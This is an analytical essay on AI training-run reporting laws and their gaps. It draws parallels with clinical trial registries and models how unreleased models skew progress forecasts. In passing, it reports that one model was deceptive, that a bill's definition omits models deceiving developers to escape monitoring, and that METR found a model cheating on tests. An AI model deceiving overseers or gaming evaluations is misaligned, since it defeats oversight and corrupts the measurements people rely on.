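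An abandoned training run can pass the European threshold without reaching the American one. If a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations proceeds evenly over 100 days, it passes the European threshold of 10^25 on the seventh day and the American threshold of 10^26 on the 63rd. If the company stops the run on day 50, a law with a threshold of 10^26 that counts only computation already used would not cover it.

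The European duty also has gaps. It applies to a "provider", which the Act defines largely by whether the company places a model on the market, and Recital 97 excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe should therefore give notice during training, but a company that never plans to sell its model can argue that it does not have to.

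The guidelines treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it supplies to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, which may or may not count as such a use.

The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as a single model. The developer therefore may not need to file a new notice for a version made by further reinforcement learning, even though much recent progress has come from that stage.

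A notification must show that the model meets the threshold, but need not describe how well the model performs. Companies that signed the Commission's code of practice also submit a report on each model's risks, but only around the time they put the model on the market. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protections for trade secrets and other confidential information. The Article does not require the list to include abandoned runs, or the size and date of any run.

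The duty to notify began on August 2, 2025, but for a year the Commission could not fine companies that ignored it. In August 2026 it gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

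### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, but the law does not require them to report training runs. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

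SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Office might therefore learn almost nothing about a mediocre internal model that its developer had judged harmless, even if it learned a good deal about a powerful one.

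The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, using anonymised and combined information. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the Office from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law and uses the same compute threshold, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Illinois has a closely related statute, SB 315.

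### Federal policy and bills in 2026

In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered by using a classified test of hacking ability rather than a compute threshold. The order expressly rules out using the section that creates this scheme to impose a licensing requirement.

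Federal practice has since become firmer. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the White House announced a further order and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The next month a new White House task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By December it had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. However, a company that does not plan to release a disappointing model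 has nothing to submit for approval.

Congress has considered several bills but passed none. An early draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state frontier AI laws (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A bill introduced in the House on June 25 would have required developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

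The FRONTIER Act, which six members from both parties introduced on July 23, has the most detailed reporting requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model above 10^26 operations. That definition seems to include abandoned runs, but the reporting duties don't cover them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes reports on releases and critical safety incidents, and a registry that lists developers but not their runs. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

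The largest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, so it might well learn of a shelved model. But it would be explicitly required to refer a model to the Commerce Secretary only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, which a weak model would be very unlikely to pose.

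Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger bills have appeared. The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, so officials would probably learn of most finished models. Hashim and colleagues say most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have blocked states from adding duties of this kind.

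| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Threshold in operations | What triggers a report, and when it is due | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and Commerce's draft rule | Rescinded; never final | 10^26 | A run under way or planned within six months; quarterly | Commerce Department | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | A model that meets or will meet the threshold; two weeks | European Commission | A list of models |
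| SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Release, by the release date; incident, 15 days or 24 hours; internal-use risk, every three months by default | Public for releases; mainly the Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Release reports; combined incident data from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Largely as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Public for releases; a new state office for incidents | Release reports |
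| Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | None; classified hacking test | Planned release; up to 30 days' access beforehand | Federal agencies | Nothing required |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not passed; since revised | 10^26 | Release, by the release date; incident; catastrophic risk | Public for releases; Commerce Department for the rest | Release reports, redacted audits, registry of developers |

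### Four unreleased models under each rule

Suppose a large American company plans to train four models, using 1.6 × 10^26 operations for each. It abandons the first halfway through pretraining, shelves the second after finishing it because the results are disappointing, uses the third only in-house, and cancels the release of the fourth because of safety problems. Each cell in the table shows first whether an authority would learn of the model through the rule, and then whether a forecaster with access only to public documents would. Leaks and voluntary announcements don't count.

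| Rule | Abandoned halfway | Finished but shelved | Used only in-house | Release cancelled for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's draft rule, had it taken effect | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if meant for the EU market / Unlikely | Yes, if meant for the EU market / Unlikely | Unclear / Unlikely | Yes, if meant for the EU market / Unlikely |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | No / No | Probably not / No | Probably, in a risk summary / No | Only after an incident or in-house use / No |
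| Order 14409 | No / No | No / No | Only if the company volunteers it / No | Only if the company had already submitted it / No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No / No | Probably not / No | If it poses a catastrophic risk / No | After an incident, or if it poses a catastrophic risk / No |

Forecasters could not rely on any rule to learn about any of the four. Of the laws in force, only the European one is likely to make a developer report a disappointing model to an authority, and only if the developer had meant to sell it in Europe.

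GPT-4.5 was above the Commerce rule's threshold, by a rough estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations. The January 2024 survey also asked companies about models they were planning, so officials may have known of Orion many months before the press reported its troubles. Behemoth, at roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, was below every American threshold. It was above the European one, but Meta trained it before the duty to notify began.

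Whether a developer must file a report can depend on how the law defines its terms, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The model was reportedly deceptive, but SB 53 counts deception as an incident only if the model deceives its developer to escape controls, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, and misbehaviour found in ordinary pre-release testing might not qualify either. In Europe, OpenAI might not have needed to give separate notice of version 6.1 if that version came from the same pretraining run as its predecessor.

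### Reporting that a run exists and reporting how it turned out

Notices that large training runs exist give forecasters the total number of runs, which they need to calculate a success rate. Suppose several companies report 20 large runs in a year, all now finished, and release eight models. A forecaster who could see the notices would know that 12 runs had not led to a product. If all 12 models had disappointed, the success rate would be 40%. If six of them were strong models that the companies kept in-house, it would be 70%. The notices would show how many results were missing from the public record, but not whether those omissions made progress look faster or slower than it was.

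To find out, the forecaster would need four facts about each run: how much computation it used, what loss the developer had predicted, what loss the model reached, and what the developer did with the model. Marin published the first three for its 129-billion-parameter model. But a developer could make itself look good by predicting a loss that was easy to beat, so an authority would also need results from the small runs used to make the prediction.

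None of the rules in the tables requires a report of this kind. The authorities wrote them to manage danger, and disappointing models are rarely dangerous. Where the rules cover results, the required results concern how dangerous a model is. Commerce would have received red-team results on weapons, hacking and self-replication, and California receives summaries of catastrophic risk. These results are poor evidence about progress, because a model that fails to help a novice build a weapon may have good safeguards or may be incompetent.

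### Objections and replies

Developers' most serious objection is that reports could reveal trade secrets. A report could save rivals the money they would spend repeating a failed run, and the size and timing of a planned run could help them guess when the next model would arrive. The usual reply is to keep the reports confidential, which protects the company but does not help forecasters.

Publishing only industry totals would not fully hide each company's runs from its competitors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the FRONTIER Act's top tier at roughly five companies, few enough that each could subtract its own runs from the total and make a fair guess about the rest. Delaying publication is a better compromise, because the details of a run matter much less to competitors after a year or two, but forecasters can still use them to estimate long-run trends.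 However, delayed figures would come too late to warn anyone of a plateau that had just begun.

A government file on where companies train their best models and how they protect the weights would attract spies. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The risk of spying is a good reason to be careful with the security questions in the department's proposal, but it is a weaker objection to a register limited to computation, dates and results, which would not help anyone break into a data centre.

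The burden of a simple reporting rule looks small. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all the newly covered companies, and that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, less than half a percent of the estimated $225 million cost of one training run of 10^26 operations. The estimate of hours may have been too low, since officials could have asked any number of follow-up questions.

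The complaint that these laws overlap is more reasonable. SB 53 partly addresses it by letting California designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, so that a company following the federal rules complies with both. The July FRONTIER Act would have solved the problem by blocking state laws, which would have been simpler for companies but would have removed the state duties even if the federal agency turned out to be weak.

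Agencies may also lack the staff or the definitions to make reporting work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared a proposed federal framework for frontier AI with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. This is a strong objection to rules based on incidents but a weaker one to a compute threshold, because a company can count operations far more easily than it can decide whether a model's behaviour was "critical".

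Thresholds based on computation go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below even the European threshold. By Kaplan's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models already fall outside the American definitions.

A rule can make this worse by counting each training run separately, as Commerce's draft did. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 6 × 10^25 for a separate reinforcement learning run would have stayed below the threshold both times, even though the model took 1.4 × 10^26 in total. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by adding up the operations from all stages.

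Lawmakers can keep thresholds current by providing for updates. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in 2027. The July FRONTIER Act required officials to account for efficiency gains, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but allowed them only to raise it. Lawmakers could also select companies by how much they spend on AI development, as the FRONTIER Act does for its larger tiers, and require each to list its ten largest training runs of the year. That duty would still apply as models became cheaper to train.

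Order 14409 uses a test of what a model can do instead of the amount of computation used to train it. This makes sense for security officials, who care about dangerous models however little computation went into training them. But it brings back the original problem for forecasters, because a model counts only if it performs well.

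## What trial registration did to hidden results in medicine

No law yet makes AI developers report how their training runs turned out, so the best evidence on whether such a duty would work comes from medicine. Drug companies and universities used to publish trials that went well and leave many of the others unpublished. Since 2000, journals and governments have tried to stop this with public registers, in which researchers describe a trial in advance and later post its results.

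### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in print

Unpublished trials are normally hard to count, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, had a nearly complete list of antidepressant trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in an application to sell a drug, state beforehand how it will measure and analyse the outcome, and hand over the raw data afterwards. It can still choose which of those trials to send to a medical journal.

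*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers looked for an article that matched it on details such as the drug, doses, number of patients and lead investigator, and asked the manufacturer if they found none. Few articles named a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether a trial has succeeded, so the researchers used the first comparison with placebo that the article reported.

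| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were positive. Unpublished trials explain only about half of this gap. If the 23 missing trials had stayed unpublished but every article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of 51 (73%) would have looked positive. The rest of the gap came from 11 articles that presented a failed or doubtful trial as a success. Each highlighted a result more favourable than the primary outcome, and nine left out the primary outcome altogether.

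The drugs did beat placebo. Their average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

These results show a risk of confidential registers, such as the one the Commerce Department proposed for AI in 2024. Selective reporting in the journals misled doctors, who could not easily see the FDA's files, but not FDA officials, who had the plan and outcome of every one of these trials.

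### Heart trials before and after 2000

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American register, opened in 2000. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two later changes. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and introduced a requirement to post results.

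*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

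Kaplan and Irvin point to the choice of outcome as an explanation. Before registration, a team could measure many things and present the most favourable as its main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their teams had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate. Missing trials are unlikely to explain the difference, because nearly all of the institute's large trials are published.

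The two researchers acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't prove registration caused the fall, because other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. A shift to tougher comparisons looks like a weak explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

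By a rough count from the paper's list of trials, the success rate also fell among trials that counted events such as deaths and heart attacks, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Later trials more often counted such events, which are harder to prevent than high blood pressure or a narrowed artery, but that change doesn't seem to explain the whole fall. The trials' dates weaken the case that registration made the difference, because 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the register opened. Their teams could not have registered them at the outset, so the register can't have shaped the original designs, though the teams could still have declared a primary outcome before seeing the results.

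### Other evidence that advance commitment matters

Some psychology journals go further than registration by offering "Registered Reports", for which the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these papers with 152 ordinary ones. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Bias need not account for the whole gap, since researchers may choose the format to test riskier ideas or repeat findings they doubt, but it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are correct 96% of the time.

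Antidepressants provide a second before-and-after comparison. In their follow-up, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Half were positive, as with the older drugs. Journals published all 15 positive trials and accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of negative trials, by a slightly different count from the one in the table. The published benefit was about a fifth too large, compared with a third for the older drugs.

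The follow-up also lists the public registration number of each trial that had one. Six of the eight negative trials with a number appeared in print as negative, compared with one of the seven without. This fits the idea that registration made failures harder to hide, but five of the seven unregistered trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could account for most of the difference. The researchers think new rules played a major part in the overall improvement, but accept that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have brought it about anyway.

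### How well researchers have obeyed

Under the American rules, researchers must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results within a year of its primary completion date, roughly when they finish collecting data on the main outcome (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). In spring 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not say what period it had examined.

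An independent tracker puts the share of missing clinical trial results at 21.5%, according to the campaign group TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*. The group blames a badly written law, which forces officials to go through each trial's files to decide whether the law covers it.

Even the lower figure could allow a lot of bias, since only 31% of the older antidepressant trials were missing from the journals. But a public register, unlike the journals, lets readers see that a registered trial exists and that its result is missing.

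The legal duty does seem to increase the posting of results. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 811 trials of one class of diabetes drugs, all past their primary completion date. Researchers had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials under the legal duty (89%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26%). Industry funding may explain part of this gap, because trials with it posted results about four times as often as the rest, and the law may have covered a larger share of them.

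Enforcement has been light. The FDA can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader (2026), but TranspariMED reports that it has never imposed one. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the agency rejected a petition for fines, though it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA sent formal notices to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

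In March the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, and says similar reminders have worked well in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". The group plans to count how many results appear after the reminders.

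European law also provides for fines, but *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that half of the medicine trials in one academic study were violating a new transparency law. Companies have done better than public institutions, at least in France. Among trials completed there in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector ones had results in registers within three years, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). This is mildly encouraging for a register of large training runs, because nearly all the entries would come from a few big companies.

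### What a register of training runs could copy

Medical registers rely on four features, each of which deals with a different way of hiding a failure: entry before the outcome is known, a stated target, a public record and a duty to report the result.

| Feature | What it makes harder | Equivalent for a training run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early entry | Dropping a failure without trace | Notice before the run starts | Engineers see results from the first day |
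| Stated target | Switching to a more flattering measure | A predicted loss or benchmark score | No single measure captures a model's value |
| Public record | Informing officials but nobody else | An entry that anyone can read | Rivals can read it too |
| Duty to report | Leaving an entry without a result | The final loss or score, and what became of the model | A developer can call a dead run "paused" |

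Early registration would be the easiest feature to copy, since a developer has to set aside thousands of chips before a large run. But the deadline would have to be stricter than in medicine. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, so a team learns little about the outcome in the first three weeks. Engineers watch the loss throughout a training run, and three weeks into a 100-day run they may already know that it is going badly. With a 21-day grace period, a company could drop its worst runs before it had to register them.

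Choosing a target is harder. Marin has shown that a developer can publish a prediction of pretraining loss in advance. But OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so a register based on loss would have missed one of the most important advances of the period. Reinforcement learning runs would need targets on named benchmarks, and a developer could then train its model for those tests at the expense of other abilities. Even an imperfect target would stop a developer from choosing the best-looking result later, as naming one outcome in advance does in heart trials, which also have many possible outcomes.

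Plans also change more during a training run than during a trial. Changing the drug halfway through a trial would probably ruin the experiment, but Marin rescued the training run of its 32-billion-parameter model by changing the model's design partway through. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, and a register of training runs could do the same. Marin's public experiment records do this in greater detail. Readers would still have to decide whether the final result fairly tested the original prediction.

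A register would also need to record why a run fell short. Lee proposes three categories: failures of method, sound experiments with a negative answer, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. Many disappointing runs would probably belong in the third category at first, as SmolLM3's did until Hugging Face found the bug.

Competition is a more serious obstacle to registering AI training runs than to registering drug trials. Drug companies' rivals also read the register, but patents usually stop them from selling the same drug, whereas AI developers rely mainly on secrecy.

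Voluntary announcements are a poor substitute for a public record. When companies announced that the FDA had declined to approve a product, they left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to a 2015 internal analysis cited in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). AI developers can be similarly selective when they explain why they cancelled a model.

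Some medical teams have deliberately left completed trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results, according to earlier research cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. An AI company could similarly keep an abandoned training run listed as "paused" for years. The duty to report would therefore need a deadline that did not depend on how the company described the run. For example, a rule could require a result, or a statement that there was none, within a year of the planned end date.

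Medicine also had gatekeepers that researchers needed. Companies gave the FDA full results because they wanted approval. Registration rose sharply once journals required it, before Congress made it compulsory for many trials. AI developers don't need journals, but they like to advertise their positions on public rankings. Arena or Epoch AI could refuse to list any model whose developer had not registered the training run before it began. This rule would also cover failed runs, because developers can't know in advance which runs will produce a model worth advertising.

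## How the filter distorts estimates of progress, plateaus and timelines

No public register shows how many training runs have failed, so forecasters work from the models that companies choose to release. How badly this misleads them depends on what they want to estimate. Releases can give them a nearly correct rate of public progress but a very wrong idea of what the next run will achieve or cost.

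### Comparing the cases

| Case | What outsiders could not see | Who revealed it | Estimate at risk | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (GPT-4.5) | How much the extra computation had helped | Insiders in 2024, OpenAI in 2026 | Return on scale | Too high before the leaks; too low for readers who took them as proof of a wall |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Whether it improved as much as its size predicted | Unnamed insiders and an unsourced article, which disagree | Return on scale | Unknown |
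| DeepSeek R2 | Failed training on Huawei chips | Unnamed insiders | Date when Chinese chips can train frontier models | Too early |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta's decision to drop the model | Unnamed insiders | Cost per advance | Too low |
| Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena | Scores of the variants Meta passed over | Outside researchers found the variants but not the scores | Ranking of companies | Too kind to Meta |
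| OpenAI's ten advances in mathematics | Number of problems tried | Nobody, apart from a rumour | Success rate and cost per proof | Rate too high, cost too low |
| Astra before its release, and Model 2 | A model stronger than the company's public ones | The companies | Level of the frontier | Too low |

Hidden failures mostly distort estimates of what an attempt is likely to yield, while hidden successes distort estimates of how good the best models already are. For example, a forecaster who never hears of Behemoth will think Meta gets more from each large model than it does. Claude 3.5 Opus could be a hidden failure or a hidden success, so nobody can say which way it would shift an estimate.

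Leaks can also replace one error with another. The insiders who talked about Orion gave no measurements, and many readers overcorrected. Some ended up with worse forecasts of AI progress than if they had watched only the releases.

### Hidden failures appear as longer gaps

A simple example with invented numbers shows which estimates hidden failures distort. A company trains one model after another, and each run takes six months. Each new model's gain over the current product, in points on some test, is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 10. The company releases a model only if it gains more than 5 points. Otherwise it shelves the model, keeps selling the old one and tries again.

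The average gain among released models is

E[X | X > t] = m + s·φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (t − m)/s

Here X is the gain, m its mean, s its standard deviation and t the release threshold. Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, and φ(a) is the curve's height at a. With these inputs, a is −0.5, Φ(a) is 0.309 and φ(a) is 0.352. The company therefore releases about 69% of its models, and the average gain of the released models is 10 + 10 × 0.352/0.691, or about 15.1 points.

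Suppose a forecaster knows that a training run takes six months and sees that new models gain 15.1 points on average. Expecting that gain every six months, the forecaster predicts progress of 2.5 points a month. But nearly a third of the runs produce no release, so releases come 8.7 months apart on average. The true public rate is 15.1 divided by 8.7, or about 1.74 points a month, which makes the forecast 45% too high.

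A second forecaster, who knows nothing about the company's schedule, plots each release against its date and draws a line through the points. Given enough releases, that line has the correct slope of 1.74. The shelved runs are missing from the plot, but the time they took is still there, as longer gaps between the points. (The rate is slightly above the 1.67 points a month that the average run would give, because the company can ignore its worst runs. The average shelved model scores 1.4 points below the one already on sale.)

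Trends plotted against calendar time therefore already include most of the delay caused by hidden failures. They capture less of it for the most recent period, because a plot of releases ends at the last one and omits the time since then. When several companies compete, a rival's release can also fill the gap that one company's failure would have left. The industry-wide trend remains accurate, but it shows even less about how often each company fails.

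Dates don't correct estimates of returns and costs in the same way. If each run costs $200 million, another invented figure, an outsider who counts only released models will estimate that a point costs $13 million, when it really costs $19 million. An investor who funds ten more runs based on past releases will expect 151 points but get 104 on average.

OpenAI's spending illustrates the difference between progress over time and progress per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. The company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points in the first year and 12 in the second, so each point cost roughly $300 million in 2024 and $730 million in 2025. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI also does research that the index doesn't measure and a point may not represent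 equal progress at both ends of the scale. But someone who looked only at final training runs would have concluded that progress was getting cheaper, because GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

### What silence about a model implies

When outsiders know that a company has trained a model, the company's later silence can be evidence that the model disappointed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of large runs disappoint, and that the company stays silent about 90% of its disappointments and 10% of its successes. Out of 100 runs, it would stay silent about 27 of the 30 disappointments and 7 of the 70 successes. Of those 34 silent runs, 27 were disappointments, so silence raises the chance of disappointment from 30% to about 79%.

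Now suppose the company keeps quiet about 40% of its successes, perhaps because it considers them dangerous or wants them for its own research. There are then 28 silent successes and the same 27 silent disappointments, so the chance that a silent run disappointed falls to about 49%.

| Successes the company keeps quiet about | Silent runs out of 100 | Silent runs that disappointed |
|---|---|---|
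| 10% | 34 | 79% |
| 40% | 55 | 49% |
| 90% | 90 | 30% |

The company hides 90% of its failures in every row. Silence becomes less informative only because the company starts hiding successes too. In the last row it hides both at the same rate, so outsiders learn nothing from its silence and should keep their original estimate of 30%. If it hid more than 90% of its successes, silence would be weak evidence that the model had succeeded.

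Commentators who in 2024 interpreted the disappearance of Claude 3.5 Opus as a failure were in effect using something like the first row. The second row is probably closer to the situation in late 2026, although nobody has measured how often companies hide their successes. A company can also withhold a model without staying silent about it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public but published its scores, so for a forecaster it counts as an announced success.

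### A constant filter and a changing one

Hidden successes mainly affect the level of a trend. Suppose the best model inside a company improves by one point a month, and the public always sees a model's scores six months after the company does. Because the delay is constant, the public trend line is six points too low but has the right slope.

A changing delay does tilt it. If the delay shrinks from six months to nothing over the course of a year, the public sees 18 months of progress in 12, and the line rises 50% too fast. If the delay grows from nothing to six months over a year, the public sees only half the progress. In general,

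public slope = true slope × (1 − change in delay per month)

If a company stops disclosing new models, the public record of its progress falls another month behind every month. That record shows no improvement, which looks like a plateau however fast the models are improving.

A change in release standards has a similar effect. If the company in the first model raised its release threshold from 5 points to 15, perhaps because launches had become more expensive, it would release only 31% of its models. The average release would look more impressive, with a gain of 21.4 points, but the public rate of progress would fall from 1.74 points a month to 1.10 even though the quality of the runs had not changed.

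Actual delays have varied considerably. Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, until September 2024. Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally.

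These delays start from different events, so they are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value they give a rough upper limit on how much of the recent acceleration a shrinking delay could explain. If the delay fell from ten months in September 2024 to one month in April 2026, the public saw 28 months of progress in 19 months, and the trend looked 47% steeper than it was. Epoch AI measures growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. Dividing 14 by 1.47 gives an underlying rate of about 9.5, which is still well above 6, so faster disclosure could explain only part of the acceleration.

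Buck expected competition to shorten release delays further, unless one company pulled far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. The safety delays of 2026 are another reason release delays might lengthen. If they do, public trends will rise more slowly than the companies' internal ones.

### How METR and Epoch AI select their models

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 frontier models and four that were slightly behind. It plotted each model's horizon against the date its developer first announced the model, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days. Using calendar time protects this trend against hidden failures, but a successful model counts only from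 the day its developer chooses to announce it.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's result together. A constant delay likewise leaves the slope unchanged, because it lowers every point on the line by the same amount.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and the measurement is sound, but it lacks the capacity to test every model. One version of the page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result. Developers can also influence what METR publishes. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The summary still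 reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, so the approval process didn't remove everything unflattering.

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. It left some out because they had been too far behind the frontier at release to change the trend much. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look about a quarter faster. This was mainly because of the new tasks rather than the omissions. According to METR, the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for some newer ones.

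Epoch AI is even more selective with its index, since it fits the trend lines only to models that set a record on release. In data from September 2026, only 23 of the more than 150 models with scores determined the two lines. Withholding a model that would not have set a record therefore does not change the trend. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 when the best model had about 145, so it did not affect either line. If Meta had released Behemoth with a similar score, it would not have affected them either.

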